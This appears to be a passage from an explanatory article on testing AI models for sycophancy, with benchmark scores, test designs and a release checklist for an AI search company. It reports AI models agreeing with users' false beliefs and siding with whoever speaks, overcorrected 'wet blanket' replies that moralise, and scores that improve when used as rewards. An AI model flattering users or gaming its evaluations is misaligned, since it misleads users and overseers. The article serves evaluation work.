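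| Test | Results (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed messages | GPT-4o 0.145, GPT-5 main model 0.052, GPT-5 thinking model 0.040 |
| Anthropic's audit, reported in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* | Claude Opus 5 1.77, Claude Opus 5.5 1.60 |
| Reversed positions in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* | Gemini 3 Flash 5.3%, GPT-4.1-mini 6.7%, Mistral-7B 55.7% |

The scales differ, so scores in different rows can't be compared. More capable models tended to hold their position better in the independent test. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured how far 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading chat models of September 2026, supported a user's initial leaning. It found no increase in sycophancy over time, although competition for users could easily have produced one.

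Companies can also overcorrect for sycophancy. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A sycophancy score alone would not have shown this increase.

In October 2025, OpenAI added test sets for two related subjects, emotional reliance and mental health. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users held long conversations on these subjects and OpenAI checked every reply instead of only the last one. OpenAI also gave the new model conversations in which real users had flagged a factual error, and counted both new errors and repetitions of the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on both measures. This is a good way to use complaints in a release decision, because each one becomes a test of whether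 the new model repeats a known error.

Sycophancy depends on the product as well as the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave four models the same prompts through their chat products and through their developer interfaces. One of its tests needs no LLM judge. It gives the model an account of a quarrel from the person who was in the right, then one from the person who was in the wrong. The model is being sycophantic if it sides with the speaker both times.

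A search company could adapt this test by asking "How do vaccines cause autism?" and, separately, "Is there any link between vaccines and autism?" The two answers should contain the same facts. The test has to include the live search system, because the wording of a question affects which pages the system retrieves.

Such a test needs far fewer prompts than an A/B test of ratings. Suppose the old version agrees with 5% of false beliefs and the new one with 10%. The formula for N gives about 430 questions per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 1.6 million prompts to detect a 10% increase in hearts. The test needs so few questions because each one can reveal the failure and the company grades every answer.

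### A release checklist

An AI search company could combine these methods as follows:

1. Set a pass mark for each behaviour test before anyone sees the A/B results. OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts when it already had good numbers from users, which made a delay harder to justify. The mark should be a fixed limit, because a rule of "no worse than the current version" can be too lenient if the current version is already sycophantic.

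2. Test the finished version with search, memory and the system prompt all switched on. Changes that look harmless separately can add up, and users never meet the model without the rest of the product.

3. Ask questions that contain false beliefs, and mix in others where the user is right. The first kind reveals sycophancy, and the second reveals a model that has merely learned to contradict people. If the version fails on either, it doesn't go out, however popular it is.

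4. Have annotators check the facts in a random sample of answers from both versions. Users can like an answer that recommends the wrong weedkiller, so neither their ratings nor a test of sycophancy will reliably reveal it.

5. Keep some of the test questions, and at least one way of grading them, out of training. A score that has served as a reward may improve more than the behaviour does.

6. If experienced testers say that something feels off, wait until someone has worked out what it is and written a test for it. At OpenAI, this vague impression was the only check that pointed to the problem.

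7. Run the A/B test only after these steps, since it exposes real people to the new version. Fix the number of users in advance and calculate the error by user, because repeated looks at the results and heavy users both make chance differences look real. Grade a random sample of answers from each group as well, to see how often faults occur in ordinary traffic.

8. Treat a fall in ratings as a reason to investigate, and never let a rise cancel a failed test. In the vaccine example, a company that trusted the ratings would release the version with the misleading answer. A fall may mean that the answers are broken or that users dislike being corrected, and someone has to read the answers to find out which.

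9. Release the version in stages, tell users what has changed, and keep an older version ready that has passed the same tests. Some faults will appear only when millions of people use the product. OpenAI needed about a day to undo its update, and the model it went back to was sycophantic too.
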